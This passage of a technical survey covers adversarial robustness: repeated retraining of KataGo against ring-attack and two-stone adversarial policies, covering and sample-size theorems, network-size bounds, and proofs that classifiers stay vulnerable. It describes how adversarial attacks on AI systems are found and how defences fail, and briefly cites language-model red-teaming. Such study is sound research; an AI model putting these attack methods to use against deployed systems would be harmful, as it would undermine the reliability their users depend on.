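The study is weak evidence that retraining is a never-ending defence, though. It reports only one round of retraining, and gives no success rate for the new attacks or limit on their size. The researchers also retrained only the network's last few layers. They left the much larger part that extracts features from the image unchanged, so the next attacker could still exploit any weakness there. Retraining the whole network might have worked better.

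### Repeated retraining of a Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 by 19 points, and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move, it uses a neural network to guide its search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He said afterwards that he wasn't confident he could do so consistently.

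An attacker in Go can only make legal moves, so it can't add a faint pattern to the input. The closest equivalent of an adversarial example is a position in which KataGo makes a losing blunder that an ordinary player would avoid. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker to reach such positions by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network to predict its replies but couldn't see the weights. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then to surround and capture the whole ring, because KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. The attacker won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo using 4,096 visits, but it loses to amateurs.

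Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether retraining could remove the weakness. They chose Go because it ought to be easy to defend. Go programs play far better than people, an attacker has few legal moves, and playing well against attackers doesn't inherently conflict with playing well in general.

They first examined the patches that KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already made. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, began from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. The games continued from these stored positions with new moves, so this was slightly more than retraining on a fixed list. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that by May 2023 the patched network won 94.1% of games against the original attacker without any search.

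Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers that did much better. One beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits, using another version of the ring. A second used an unrelated method, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating an earlier position. Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024, and by May the attacks' win rates had fallen to 3% and 0%. The researchers then fine-tuned an older attacker against the May network, and it won 75% of games by using a larger ring.

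Their own defence ran for nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. Games against a frozen copy of the attacker made up 18% of KataGo's training games, and the rest were self-play. The training data kept the games from every earlier round. With enough search, each version of KataGo could still beat the earlier attackers, which rules out one possible explanation for the 2017 result, that the network lost its resistance to old attacks while learning new ones. But each version remained vulnerable to the next attacker. The table shows how new attackers, all using 600 visits per move, performed against each network.

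| Network attacked | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no patches | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023, patched | New ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023, patched | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023, patched | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
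| May 2024, patched | New ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024, patched | Same attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker in the loop | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Same attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |

All the attackers in the loop used rings, which differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A person who knows how to stop one can almost certainly stop them all, usually by capturing the group inside before the ring is lost. KataGo learned to handle each version it trained on without learning the general rule. The defence also made it somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With equal search, the unpatched 2022 network beat the final version in 66% of games.

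Whether attack or defence appears to need more compute depends on what is counted. The ninth attacker took 26% as much compute to train as the network it beat, but the network's total includes the compute for the earlier attackers and for KataGo's original training, which accounts for about three quarters of the total. Within the loop itself, the nine rounds of attack took 5,114 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), 18 times as much as the 282 GPU-days for the nine rounds of defence. Most of the loop's compute therefore went into finding attacks, which a defender must also do in order to train on them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, but also that training against "a large enough corpus of attacks" might fully defend a Go program. They recommend looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute.

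Robustness may depend on the design of the training loop as well as its length. In language models, *GPT-Red* (2026) found that defenders became more robust when their attackers kept learning than when the attackers were frozen. In the Go experiments, the attackers were frozen during each round of defence.

### Attempts to fix the architecture

If the weakness came from KataGo's type of network, retraining the same type might never remove it. KataGo then used a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players, but a fine-tuned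 ring attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers now suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program only plays against an opponent with the same flaws.

A network combining the two architectures has done better, though on an easier test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that combining convolutional and transformer blocks cut the ring attack's average success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. The paper leaves other adversarial strategies to future work. Until someone trains a new attacker against this network, the result is comparable to KataGo's short-lived success against the original attacker in May 2023.

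KataGo adopted transformers in 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, describes much stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but doesn't mention ring attacks. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), quotes the former world champion Ke Jie as saying on a livestream in August that people can beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing senseless moves. He didn't specify a version of KataGo or give a win rate. It is still unknown whether a newly trained attacker could beat the newest networks.

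### From failed loops to a general claim

The Go loop had failed by the time its compute ran out, but its results show no clear trend from which to predict that a longer loop would also fail. Training the attacker took 238 GPU-days in the first round, 1,195 in the fourth, 308 in the eighth and 1,005 in the ninth. The researchers cut several of these runs short, so we can't tell from these figures whether attacks were becoming harder to find. The fifteen MNIST networks failed more consistently, but the ImageNet result shows that this pattern can't be assumed to hold on another dataset. Fictitious play, which also kept every old attack and ran for dozens of rounds, produced networks that withstood the next universal perturbation.

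Apparent successes need just as much caution. The ninth attacker in Tseng and colleagues' loop won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits. Two attackers that they trained separately from the loop won only 4% and 5% against the same network with the same search, so those two tests alone would have made the defence look close to complete at that level of search.

In principle, a finite training set could leave a Go network with no weakness. The game has a finite number of positions and possible histories, and a network that had learned the best move for each of them would have nothing left to exploit. Nobody could build that training set, so in practice robustness depends on how well a network generalises from a much smaller one. The Go experiments show only that nine rounds of one method were too few.

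## How many examples would be enough: covering arguments and sample-size theorems

A complete training set exists in principle for digital images, as it does for Go positions. If each color value can change by up to 8 out of 255, the ε-ball around one CIFAR-10 photograph holds about 10^3780 images, so a list covering all 50,000 training photographs would have about 10^3785 entries. A network that classified every entry correctly would have no adversarial examples within those balls.

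This refutes the strict reading for inputs near the training data, provided that some network can fit the whole list. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that one can when there are two classes and the attack radius is less than a quarter of the distance between them. Under these conditions, a ReLU network, in which each unit outputs the larger of its input and zero, with roughly N × d weights can correctly classify the whole ball around each of N training examples, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, N × d is about 150 million, although the theorem adds logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant. The network can be far smaller than the list because it doesn't have to store each entry separately. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training would find them.

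### A finite list with gaps

Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, proved that a finite set of examples can suffice even if inputs vary continuously. They start from a trained network and look for the smallest change to its weights that meets two conditions. The loss on the clean training data must not rise, and at every stored example the score of the correct label must exceed every other score by at least a margin δ. They assume that each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and prove that for some finite set of stored examples, an optimal solution, if one exists, is correct throughout the ε-ball around every training image that the original network classified correctly.

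The proof starts at a stored example, where the correct score leads by at least δ. Moving a distance r away changes each score by at most Lr. The correct score may fall by Lr while a rival rises by Lr, so the lead shrinks by at most 2Lr and stays positive as long as r is below δ/(2L). The network therefore classifies every point within a ball of radius δ/(2L) around each stored example correctly. A finite number of these balls cover the ε-ball, and their centres make up the list.

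The paper gives the safe radius as δ/L. This is too large by a factor of two, because the paper's L bounds each score separately. If the correct score falls at the full rate L and a rival rises at the same rate, they tie at a distance of δ/(2L). The theorem still holds, since its proof needs only a radius above zero, but halving the radius multiplies the number of examples needed by about 2^d.

The theorem also depends on two less obvious conditions. First, L has to hold for every network that training might return, because training chooses the weights after the list is fixed. Zhao and Kronqvist assume bounded weights, such as between −10^6 and 10^6, which guarantees such an L but allows it to be enormous. Second, the list has to include points that the original network already got right, since retraining could otherwise make the network get them wrong. Those points aren't adversarial examples,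 although Zhao and Kronqvist call the whole list adversarial data in the theorem.

### Counting the examples

In the ℓ∞ norm, the ε-ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε. Covering it with balls of half the radius means cutting every side in two, which gives 2^d smaller cubes. Fewer cubes would not have enough total volume to cover it. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so covering the ball around a single digit takes 2^784, or about 10^236, stored examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so covering the ball around one takes 2^3072, or about 10^925.

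Even a safe radius of 99% of ε would require a separate stored example for each of the 2^d corners of the big cube, because any two corners differ by 2ε in at least one coordinate and no ball with a radius below ε contains both. Once the radius reaches ε, the original photograph alone is enough, and the argument becomes the certified robustness of the cat classifier earlier in this report. The ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant therefore determines whether 10^925 examples are needed or only one.

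When the margin is small, the cover is even larger than the complete list of digital images in the ball. Zhao and Kronqvist suggest a δ of 10^−5 and use an ε of 0.1 on MNIST. If L were only 1, the safe radius would be 0.000005, and the cover would need 20,000 steps along each of 784 dimensions. That is about 10^3372 examples, compared with about 10^1339 digital images in the ball.

All these counts are sufficient for a guarantee, but they don't show that a network needs that many examples to be robust, because it may be correct at points the guarantee doesn't cover.

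### What fifty examples achieved

Zhao and Kronqvist accept that the number of adversarial examples needed for full robustness may be unmanageable, but conjecture that a few still bring a large improvement. To test this, they attacked the training images with PGD and kept the one to five worst failures for each label. Their algorithm replaces the conditions on the weights with linear approximations, solves the simplified problem, and repeats this for 20 rounds. The table shows accuracy under PGD attack, with the best of three settings in each case. The attack limit is 0.1 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

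| Stored examples | Smaller MNIST network | Larger MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 4.0% | 30.5% |
| 10 | 43.6% | 45.9% | 36.4% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 49.8% | 42.2% |
| 30 | 61.2% | 59.4% | 42.6% |
| 40 | 61.1% | 63.7% | 43.9% |
| 50 | 62.4% | 65.9% | 43.5% |

Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. By contrast, just adding 50 adversarial examples to the ordinary training data changed accuracy under PGD by between −0.4 and +2.5 percentage points. Fifty examples among tens of thousands barely affect an average loss, whereas the new method is designed to satisfy a separate condition for each one. The new method is slow, though, taking 19 to 30 hours on a laptop to fine-tune the small CIFAR-10 network.

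The CIFAR-10 figures probably overstate the network's robustness. The attack took only three steps, and the undefended network still classified 30.5% of images correctly. In Shafahi and colleagues' comparison, a PGD attack with the same nominal limit reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.0%. The paper also doesn't say whether the researchers recomputed the test attacks against the fine-tuned networks. With 20 or more stored examples, PGD did less damage on CIFAR-10 than the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that is normally weaker. That would be unsurprising if both sets of test images had been made for the original network.

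Even if we take the results at face value, the gains level off. For the smaller MNIST network, the first ten examples added 40 points and the last ten added about one. The experiment supports the conjecture that a few well-chosen examples can help a lot, but it provides no evidence that a few hundred would make a network robust.

### Linear classifiers need a formula instead of a list

For a linear classifier, an exact formula does the work of the 2^d corners. The attack on the cat classifier, which moved every value against the sign of its weight, is the worst one possible. If the score is w·x + b and a positive score is correct, the lowest score anywhere in the ball is therefore

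w·x + b − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

If this is positive, the classifier is correct on the entire ball. Training can include this single inequality for each image and needs no stored adversarial examples.

Even for linear classifiers, a stored list does worse than the formula, because the worst corner depends on the signs of the weights, which training can change. For any corner missing from the list, some linear classifier cuts off that corner alone and classifies the rest of the ball correctly. To rule out every such classifier, the list would have to contain all 2^d corners. The formula avoids this problem because it always uses the current weights.

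Deep networks have no such simple formula, but the formula can be applied to a linear approximation of the network. Zhao and Kronqvist tried this for small balls around their stored examples, using the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the values. The worst case is then the radius times the largest entry of the gradient. The stricter conditions helped the algorithm correct the stored examples faster, but robustness ended up about the same.

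### Data on a low-dimensional surface

The covering argument treats all 3,072 dimensions alike, but photographs occupy a very small part of that space. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) assumes that each class lies on its own k-dimensional surface, where k is much smaller than d. A sheet of paper in a room, for example, has k = 2 and d = 3. The attacker may start from any point on the surface, including points outside the training set, and move it by up to ε in any direction. A robust classifier therefore has to be correct throughout the tube of points within ε of the surface.

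They model adversarial training as an ideal learner that is correct everywhere in a ball around each training example and may give any label outside the balls. Each ball's radius is the shortest distance from the data to the halfway line between classes. They compare this learner with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example and uses no adversarial examples.

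Their main example has two flat, parallel surfaces that are 2 apart, so the halfway line is at distance 1 from each. Suppose an attacker moves an input to height ε above its surface, and the nearest training example is a distance s away along the surface. The distance between the input and that example is then √(ε² + s²). The ideal learner is guaranteed to be right only if this distance is at most 1, so s can be at most √(1 − ε²). The nearest-neighbour classifier is right as long as the other surface, at distance 2 − ε, is further from the input than the training example is, so s can be as large as 2√(1 − ε).

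The number of examples needed to leave no gap larger than s grows as 1/s^k. The ideal learner therefore needs about (2/√(1 + ε))^k times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour classifier, a factor of at least 2^(k/2). That minimum is about a million for k = 40 but only 32 for k = 10, which is roughly the value of k that Li and colleagues cite for handwritten digits.

The balls do badly because they cover so little of the tube. When a tube has many dimensions beyond those of the surface, nearly all its volume lies close to its outer edge. A point there is within ε of a training example only if it is almost directly above that example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell derived an upper bound on the share covered, which for k = 2 simplifies to

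(2π/d) × ε² × (number of examples) / (area of the surface).

They tested this on two squares with sides of 20, using a total of 450 training examples, enough for the balls of radius 1 to cover both squares. The formula shows that the balls fill at most 29% of the tube when the space has 10 extra dimensions, and at most 0.7% when it has 500.

Real networks do much better than these percentages suggest. In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) trained a small network on the same data using fresh PGD examples within the balls. Its accuracy, averaged over a range of perturbation sizes, was 94% with 10 extra dimensions and 87% with 500. The network evidently generalised well beyond the balls, which the theorem allows but doesn't assume. It was still not fully robust, whereas the nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors in the 2018 tests on this data.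 Even with 6,498 training examples, the network was less robust than nearest neighbour was with 450.

Nearest neighbour's advantage is less clear on real images. On MNIST, it kept 78% accuracy under changes of up to 0.5 that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%, but the attacker had designed those changes for the network. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it but not the network. Some of the altered digits had begun to look like their new labels, so not all of them count as adversarial examples.

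The 2019 paper also proposes a remedy: replacing each ball with a Voronoi cell, the region closer to that training example than to any other. In practice, the attack during training can move an example anywhere until it comes closer to an example of another class, so nobody has to choose ε in advance. On MNIST, this gave 76.3% accuracy under changes of up to 0.4, compared with 2.6% for a standard adversarially trained network that had only seen changes of up to 0.3. Retraining the standard network with a limit of 0.4 raised its average accuracy from 67% to 76%, compared with 81% for the new method. On CIFAR-10, the two methods tied at 29%. These tests used only simple gradient attacks, so stronger ones might lower all the figures.

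A set of examples that is sufficient for one norm can also leave the network vulnerable under another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove this for two classes that form concentric spheres. With radii of 1 and 3 in 500 dimensions, the best boundary for the ℓ2 norm stays a distance of 1 from both spheres. By their formula, the best boundary for the ℓ∞ norm comes within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.12 of the inner sphere.

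### How many ordinary examples are enough

A classifier can become robust from ordinary examples alone, as nearest neighbour shows. Learning theorists ask how many such examples a learner needs to be robust on new inputs, not only around the training set. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) answered this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a simple model, where the number is finite and quite small.

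In their model, the two classes are clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on θ and −θ. The coordinates of θ are about 1 in size, and each coordinate of a data point has random noise of up to a small constant times d^(1/4). The noise can be larger than the signal in any one coordinate, but a classifier can combine evidence from all of them. Using a single labelled example as the weights of a linear classifier gives an error rate of at most 1% on unaltered inputs.

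Linear classifiers illustrate why robustness takes more data. An attack lowers the classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Weights copied from one example are mostly noise, which makes this sum large without helping to tell the classes apart. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the average has a robust error of at most 1% once n reaches a constant times ε²√d, for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4.

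They also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust error is close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer. This holds for every type of classifier and any amount of computation. Robust learning therefore needs about √d times as much data, which is only about 55 times as much for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images.

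A small change to the data can remove the need for extra examples. In a second model, each coordinate is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding every coordinate back to +1 or −1 undoes small perturbations, so one example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why researchers have found MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, much easier to defend than CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified almost all training images under attack, but only 47% of test images.

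Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that if a class of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, some learner can come as close as desired to the robust error of the best classifier in the class, whatever changes the attacker is allowed to make. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign labels in every possible combination. The number of training examples the learner needs has a finite bound that grows at most exponentially with the VC dimension and doesn't depend on how the data are distributed.

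The learner may have to be improper, returning a classifier from outside the class, such as a majority vote among several members. Montasser and colleagues construct a class with a VC dimension of 1 in which a learner that must return a single member can fail however much data it has. Their construction uses a group of classifiers that are all correct on the unaltered inputs but wrong at points close to some of them. A learner can't tell from its sample which member is also correct near the inputs it hasn't seen. But no two members of the group are wrong at the same point, so a majority vote among any three is correct everywhere.

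Their proof also contains a better way of replacing infinitely many adversarial examples with a finite list. The learner first trains many classifiers, each robust on a small subset of the training data. It then groups together the perturbed inputs that these classifiers treat identically and keeps one representative from each group. Boosting combines the classifiers into a vote that is correct on every representative, and therefore on every perturbed input. The list only has to distinguish between inputs on which the available classifiers disagree, so it doesn't have to fill the space. For a fixed class, its length grows only as a power of the number of training examples.

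If the attacker has k possible changes per input, another version of the bound grows roughly as the logarithm of k. For the 10^3780 images around a CIFAR-10 photograph, the natural logarithm is about 8,700. Neither version gives a usable number for neural networks, because their VC dimension grows with the number of weights and is very large for networks with millions of them. The guarantee is also relative to the best network in the class, so if that network isn't robust, the learner may not be either. And the proof assumes a procedure that finds a perfectly robust fit to each subset whenever one exists. Nobody can do this efficiently for large networks in general.

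### How large the network has to be

No amount of data can make a network robust if the network is too small to represent a robust boundary. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, give the tightest bounds so far on the size needed to classify the whole ball around each of N training points correctly. The bounds depend on ρ, the attack radius divided by half the smallest distance between two points with different labels. Their main results use the ℓ2 norm. When ρ is below 1/(5N√d), where d is the input dimension, about √N weights are enough, the same as for memorising the points without robustness. For CIFAR-10, this threshold is about 0.00000007, which is smaller than the ρ of any attack of interest.

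For larger ρ, they construct networks with about Nd²ρ⁴ weights, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that for some datasets the first hidden layer needs at least ρ² × min(N − 1, d) units. With ρ = 0.5 and CIFAR-10's dimensions, the lower bound is 768 units, while the construction uses around 30 billion weights, ignoring constants. The true requirement lies somewhere between the two bounds. The lower bound is easy to meet, since an image network that applies 16 filters at every pixel has 16,384 units in its first layer.

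Li and colleagues prove that for some datasets, every ReLU network has a substantial robust test error unless its size grows exponentially with the input dimension d. This holds even when a linear classifier can separate the unaltered classes perfectly.

The construction places points on a grid in d − 1 dimensions. In the last dimension, each point lies very slightly above or below one half, depending on its label. Without an attacker, the last coordinate is enough to determine the label. An attacker can erase that difference, and the network then has to have learned the label of every grid point separately. With ten steps per dimension and d = 101, there are 10^100 grid points.

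If the labels are random, the same construction shows that the practical reading can be true for every learning method. A learner has no information about the labels of grid points missing from its training data, so when an attacker erases the last coordinate, it has to guess and will be wrong on about half of those points. Any training set that could be built in practice would include only a tiny fraction of the grid. Images are different because similar images usually have the same label. Li and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that robust accuracy falls on test images because of the size of practical networks, not a flaw in training methods. Their theorem shows that this is possible, but not that it is true of photographs. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) adds a related limit on robust test accuracy, which applies when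 fitting the training data robustly is much harder than just fitting it.

Li and colleagues show that if the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the required network size grows exponentially with roughly k instead of the input dimension d. But this result only covers attackers who stay on the surface. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiments with circles, nearly all adversarial changes pointed within 20 degrees of the perpendicular to the surface.

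## Proofs that trained networks, or all classifiers, stay vulnerable

Several theorems come close to proving the strict reading, that any network trained on any finite set of examples still has adversarial examples. Some concern networks fitted to finite data, while others cover all classifiers and follow from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Their implications for real networks depend on their assumptions, which are often much stronger than summaries of the theorems suggest.

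### A problem with too many stripes

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, proved that for certain classification problems with enough data, any ReLU network of a fixed size is either inaccurate or unstable, meaning that arbitrarily small changes to some of the training or test inputs make its output wrong. Some network of a different size is both accurate and stable on the same data.

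In this construction, the correct label depends only on the first value of the input, which lies between 0 and 1. Boundaries at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on cut this range into stripes that get narrower towards zero. The labels alternate from stripe to stripe, starting with 0 between 1/2 and 1, then 1 between 1/3 and 1/2. The second value provides a shortcut, because it equals a tiny number δ in every data point labelled 1 and zero in every data point labelled 0. A network that uses only the second value gets all the data right, but an attacker can fool it by changing that value by δ.

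A network of fixed size can't avoid this by learning the stripes. Suppose the attacker sets the second value to zero everywhere, so that all the data points lie on one line. Along a line, the output of a ReLU network is a chain of straight segments. Each unit switches on or off at most once per segment, so a layer of N units splits a segment into at most N + 1 pieces. The whole network therefore has at most

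P = (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…

segments, with one factor for each hidden layer. If the data occupy at least 3P stripes, some segment passes through three or more data points with alternating labels. A straight segment can cross the threshold between the two answers only once, so the network gets at least one of those points wrong.

The full theorem guarantees that a single perturbation, which alters at most two values, works on at least q of the inputs. It is therefore a small universal perturbation. The theorem applies once the number of training and test examples together reaches

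C × (qP)^(3/2),

where C is a constant. The power of 3/2 arises because most examples fall in the wide stripes, and the number of different stripes in a sample grows only as the 2/3 power of its size. A separate condition requires more data if the result is to hold with very high probability.

### The data condition in numbers

With q = 1, the theorem applies to a network with one hidden layer of 100 units only when there are at least 101^(3/2), or about 1,000, times C examples. For a network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units, the minimum is 1,001^15, or about 10^45, times C. The proof requires C to be at least about 4 million, so the smaller network needs at least about 4 billion examples and the larger one about 4 × 10^51. ImageNet has little more than a million photographs. With fewer examples than the minimum, the theorem implies nothing about whether a network is stable.

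Even at the threshold, it guarantees only one vulnerable input among the 4 billion. Guaranteeing 100 vulnerable inputs takes 1,000 times as much data, so the guaranteed share shrinks as the dataset grows.

The stable network is also stable only in a very limited sense. The theorem guarantees correct answers within a distance of (Cn)^(−4) of each data point, where n is at least the size of the larger of the training and test sets. For 4 billion examples this distance is below 10^−63, whereas a colour value in a digital image changes in steps of 1/255. The construction doesn't work on ordinary digital images even against a very small network, because the proof needs 303 stripes to defeat the network with 100 hidden units, and a colour value has only 256 possible settings to divide into stripes.

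Bastounis and colleagues argue that the result exposes a barrier in current methods, because engineers fix a network's size before training. They are right about their own problem, where adversarial training searches only among networks of the same size and so can't find one that is both stable and accurate. Adding data makes the problem harder because it adds stripes. But engineers can choose a larger network, and the stable one in the proof needs only about two hidden units per stripe. Also, nobody has shown that photographs contain anything like a long series of alternating stripes.

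The shortcut is more realistic than the stripes, because real networks may well rely on faint features that an attacker can erase, like the last coordinate in Li and colleagues' grid.

The 2021 paper also proves a limit on algorithms that can read the training data to any desired precision, but never exactly. For any such algorithm, there are training sets that some network of the given size fits perfectly, but the algorithm fails almost half the time to compute that network's outputs to within about a quarter. So proving that a good network exists doesn't guarantee that any training method can find it.

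### Two networks that the loss can't tell apart

In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) constructed a problem in which a network's size isn't the cause of its vulnerability. Half of the data have the label 1 and lie at the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and the other half have the label 0 and lie outside a slightly larger cube.

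One network outputs 1 inside the smaller cube and on its surface, and 0 everywhere else. It makes no errors on any training or test data, but its decision boundary passes through the corners. A small random change leaves a corner inside the cube only if it moves every coordinate inwards, which happens with probability 1/2^n. In ten dimensions, 99.9% of such changes, however tiny, alter the output. In a sample of 10,000 examples, at least 45% are almost certain to be vulnerable in this way.

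Another network with the same architecture has its boundary halfway between the two cubes. It also makes no errors, and its answer stays the same under every change up to a fixed size to any possible data point. This refutes the strict reading for this problem, since a network can fit a finite sample and have no adversarial examples within that limit. The two networks differ only in their biases, the constants added inside each unit. The output depends only on whether the score is negative, so scaling all the scores down makes this difference as small as desired without changing any answer. For the same reason, keeping the weights or the Lipschitz constant small doesn't favour the stable network.

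The theorem proves that an unstable network with zero loss exists, but not that training would find it. It also assumes a loss that depends only on the predicted labels, not on the scores used to choose them. In the unstable network, each corner has a score of exactly zero, a tie between the two labels. Training with the usual loss could improve on this by adding a constant to every score, which would also move the boundary away from the corners. Part of the instability therefore comes from the theorem's choice of loss.

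In 2021, Bastounis and colleagues wrote that no training method can remove the instability if the network's dimensions are fixed, but the 2023 paper concludes that architecture "isn't necessarily the source of the instability". Both can be right, because the striped problem has more stripes than the network has segments, while the cube problem needs only 2n units in the first hidden layer.

They also differ on adversarial training. The 2021 paper rules it out as a solution, but in 2023 Bastounis and colleagues describe it as a possible way to overcome the instability if it checks every point in the ball around each example. They warn that this could take an overwhelming amount of computation in high dimensions. Proving stability may well require such a check, but one random change to a corner would almost always reveal the fault in their unstable network.

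In their last result, Bastounis and colleagues push a few of the cube's corners outwards onto the boundary of the stable network, which then becomes unstable there. A test set that includes none of these corners doesn't reveal the instability. They conclude that one would need to certify a network on a number of inputs that grows exponentially with n. This applies only to very rare failures, though. If 1% of future inputs fell on such corners, a test set of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

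### Networks with random weights

Other recent proofs cover networks with random weights, as they are before training. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows that a short move along the gradient is enough to fool most such convolutional networks. With high probability, the score at a given input has an absolute value of at most a, the gradient there is at least C long, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving along the gradient therefore changes the score at a rate of at least 2C/3, so the score reaches zero within a distance of 3a/(2C), which is less than the 2a/C over which the bound on the gradient's change holds.

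*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves a similar result geometrically. Neither proof applies directly to trained networks, because training changes the weights and can enlarge the margins.

### One per cent of a sphere is close to all of it

An isoperimetric inequality gives the smallest boundary a set of a given size can have, or the slowest it can grow as nearby points are added. Such inequalities explain why, in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that isn't too small, a phenomenon called concentration of measure. If the set of inputs a classifier gets wrong isn't too small, then almost every input in such a space is close to an error.

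Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this on artificial data. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to determine which. They proved that if a share μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance from a random point on it to the nearest error is at most roughly

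Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. The proof uses the fact that, of all error sets with the same area, a round cap is the furthest from the rest of the sphere on average. It is therefore enough to calculate the distance to a cap.

With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the coordinate of a random point on the sphere along any fixed axis is close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere contains the points whose coordinate exceeds 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.104. Most points have a coordinate near zero, so they are only about 0.1 away from the cap, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. On a sphere in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area starts at a coordinate of 0.98, and a point on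 the equator is 1.27 away from it.

The average distance to the nearest error grows slowly as the error rate falls. Doubling it to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million points and found no errors among 20 million test points. An attack that stayed on the spheres still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18. Under the formula, the maximum average distance is about 0.23 at an error rate of one in ten million, so the network was fairly close to the best possible for that rate.

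The theorem places no limit on a classifier that makes no errors, and one of the networks tested achieved this. It squares its hidden values, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which separates the spheres perfectly if the ellipsoid's 500 coefficients all lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million ordinary points, all 500 were in this range, and the spheres contained no adversarial examples. After training on a million points, 325 coefficients were outside it. The estimated error rate was then about 10^−20, far too low for any random test to detect, but an attacker could still find errors.

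So a finite set of ordinary examples was enough here, but only with a network whose form suited the problem. The loss mattered too. When the researchers started the network from correct coefficients, further training lowered the average loss, but adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) solves the same problem with a modest amount of data, by linking points that lie within a chosen distance of each other. Points on the inner sphere are nearly all about 1.41 apart, while those on the outer sphere are farther apart. A suitable threshold therefore links all the inner points and leaves the outer points isolated. A small perturbation doesn't change this pattern, so the classifier built on it is robust.

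Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether their bound could explain errors on real digits. They constructed an artificial error set that contains 1% of MNIST but is on average 6.59 from the images. A network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, yet its errors were on average only 1.3 away. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows much greater robustness at the same ordinary error rate. The book *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the sphere result a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

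### When a changed label is not an error

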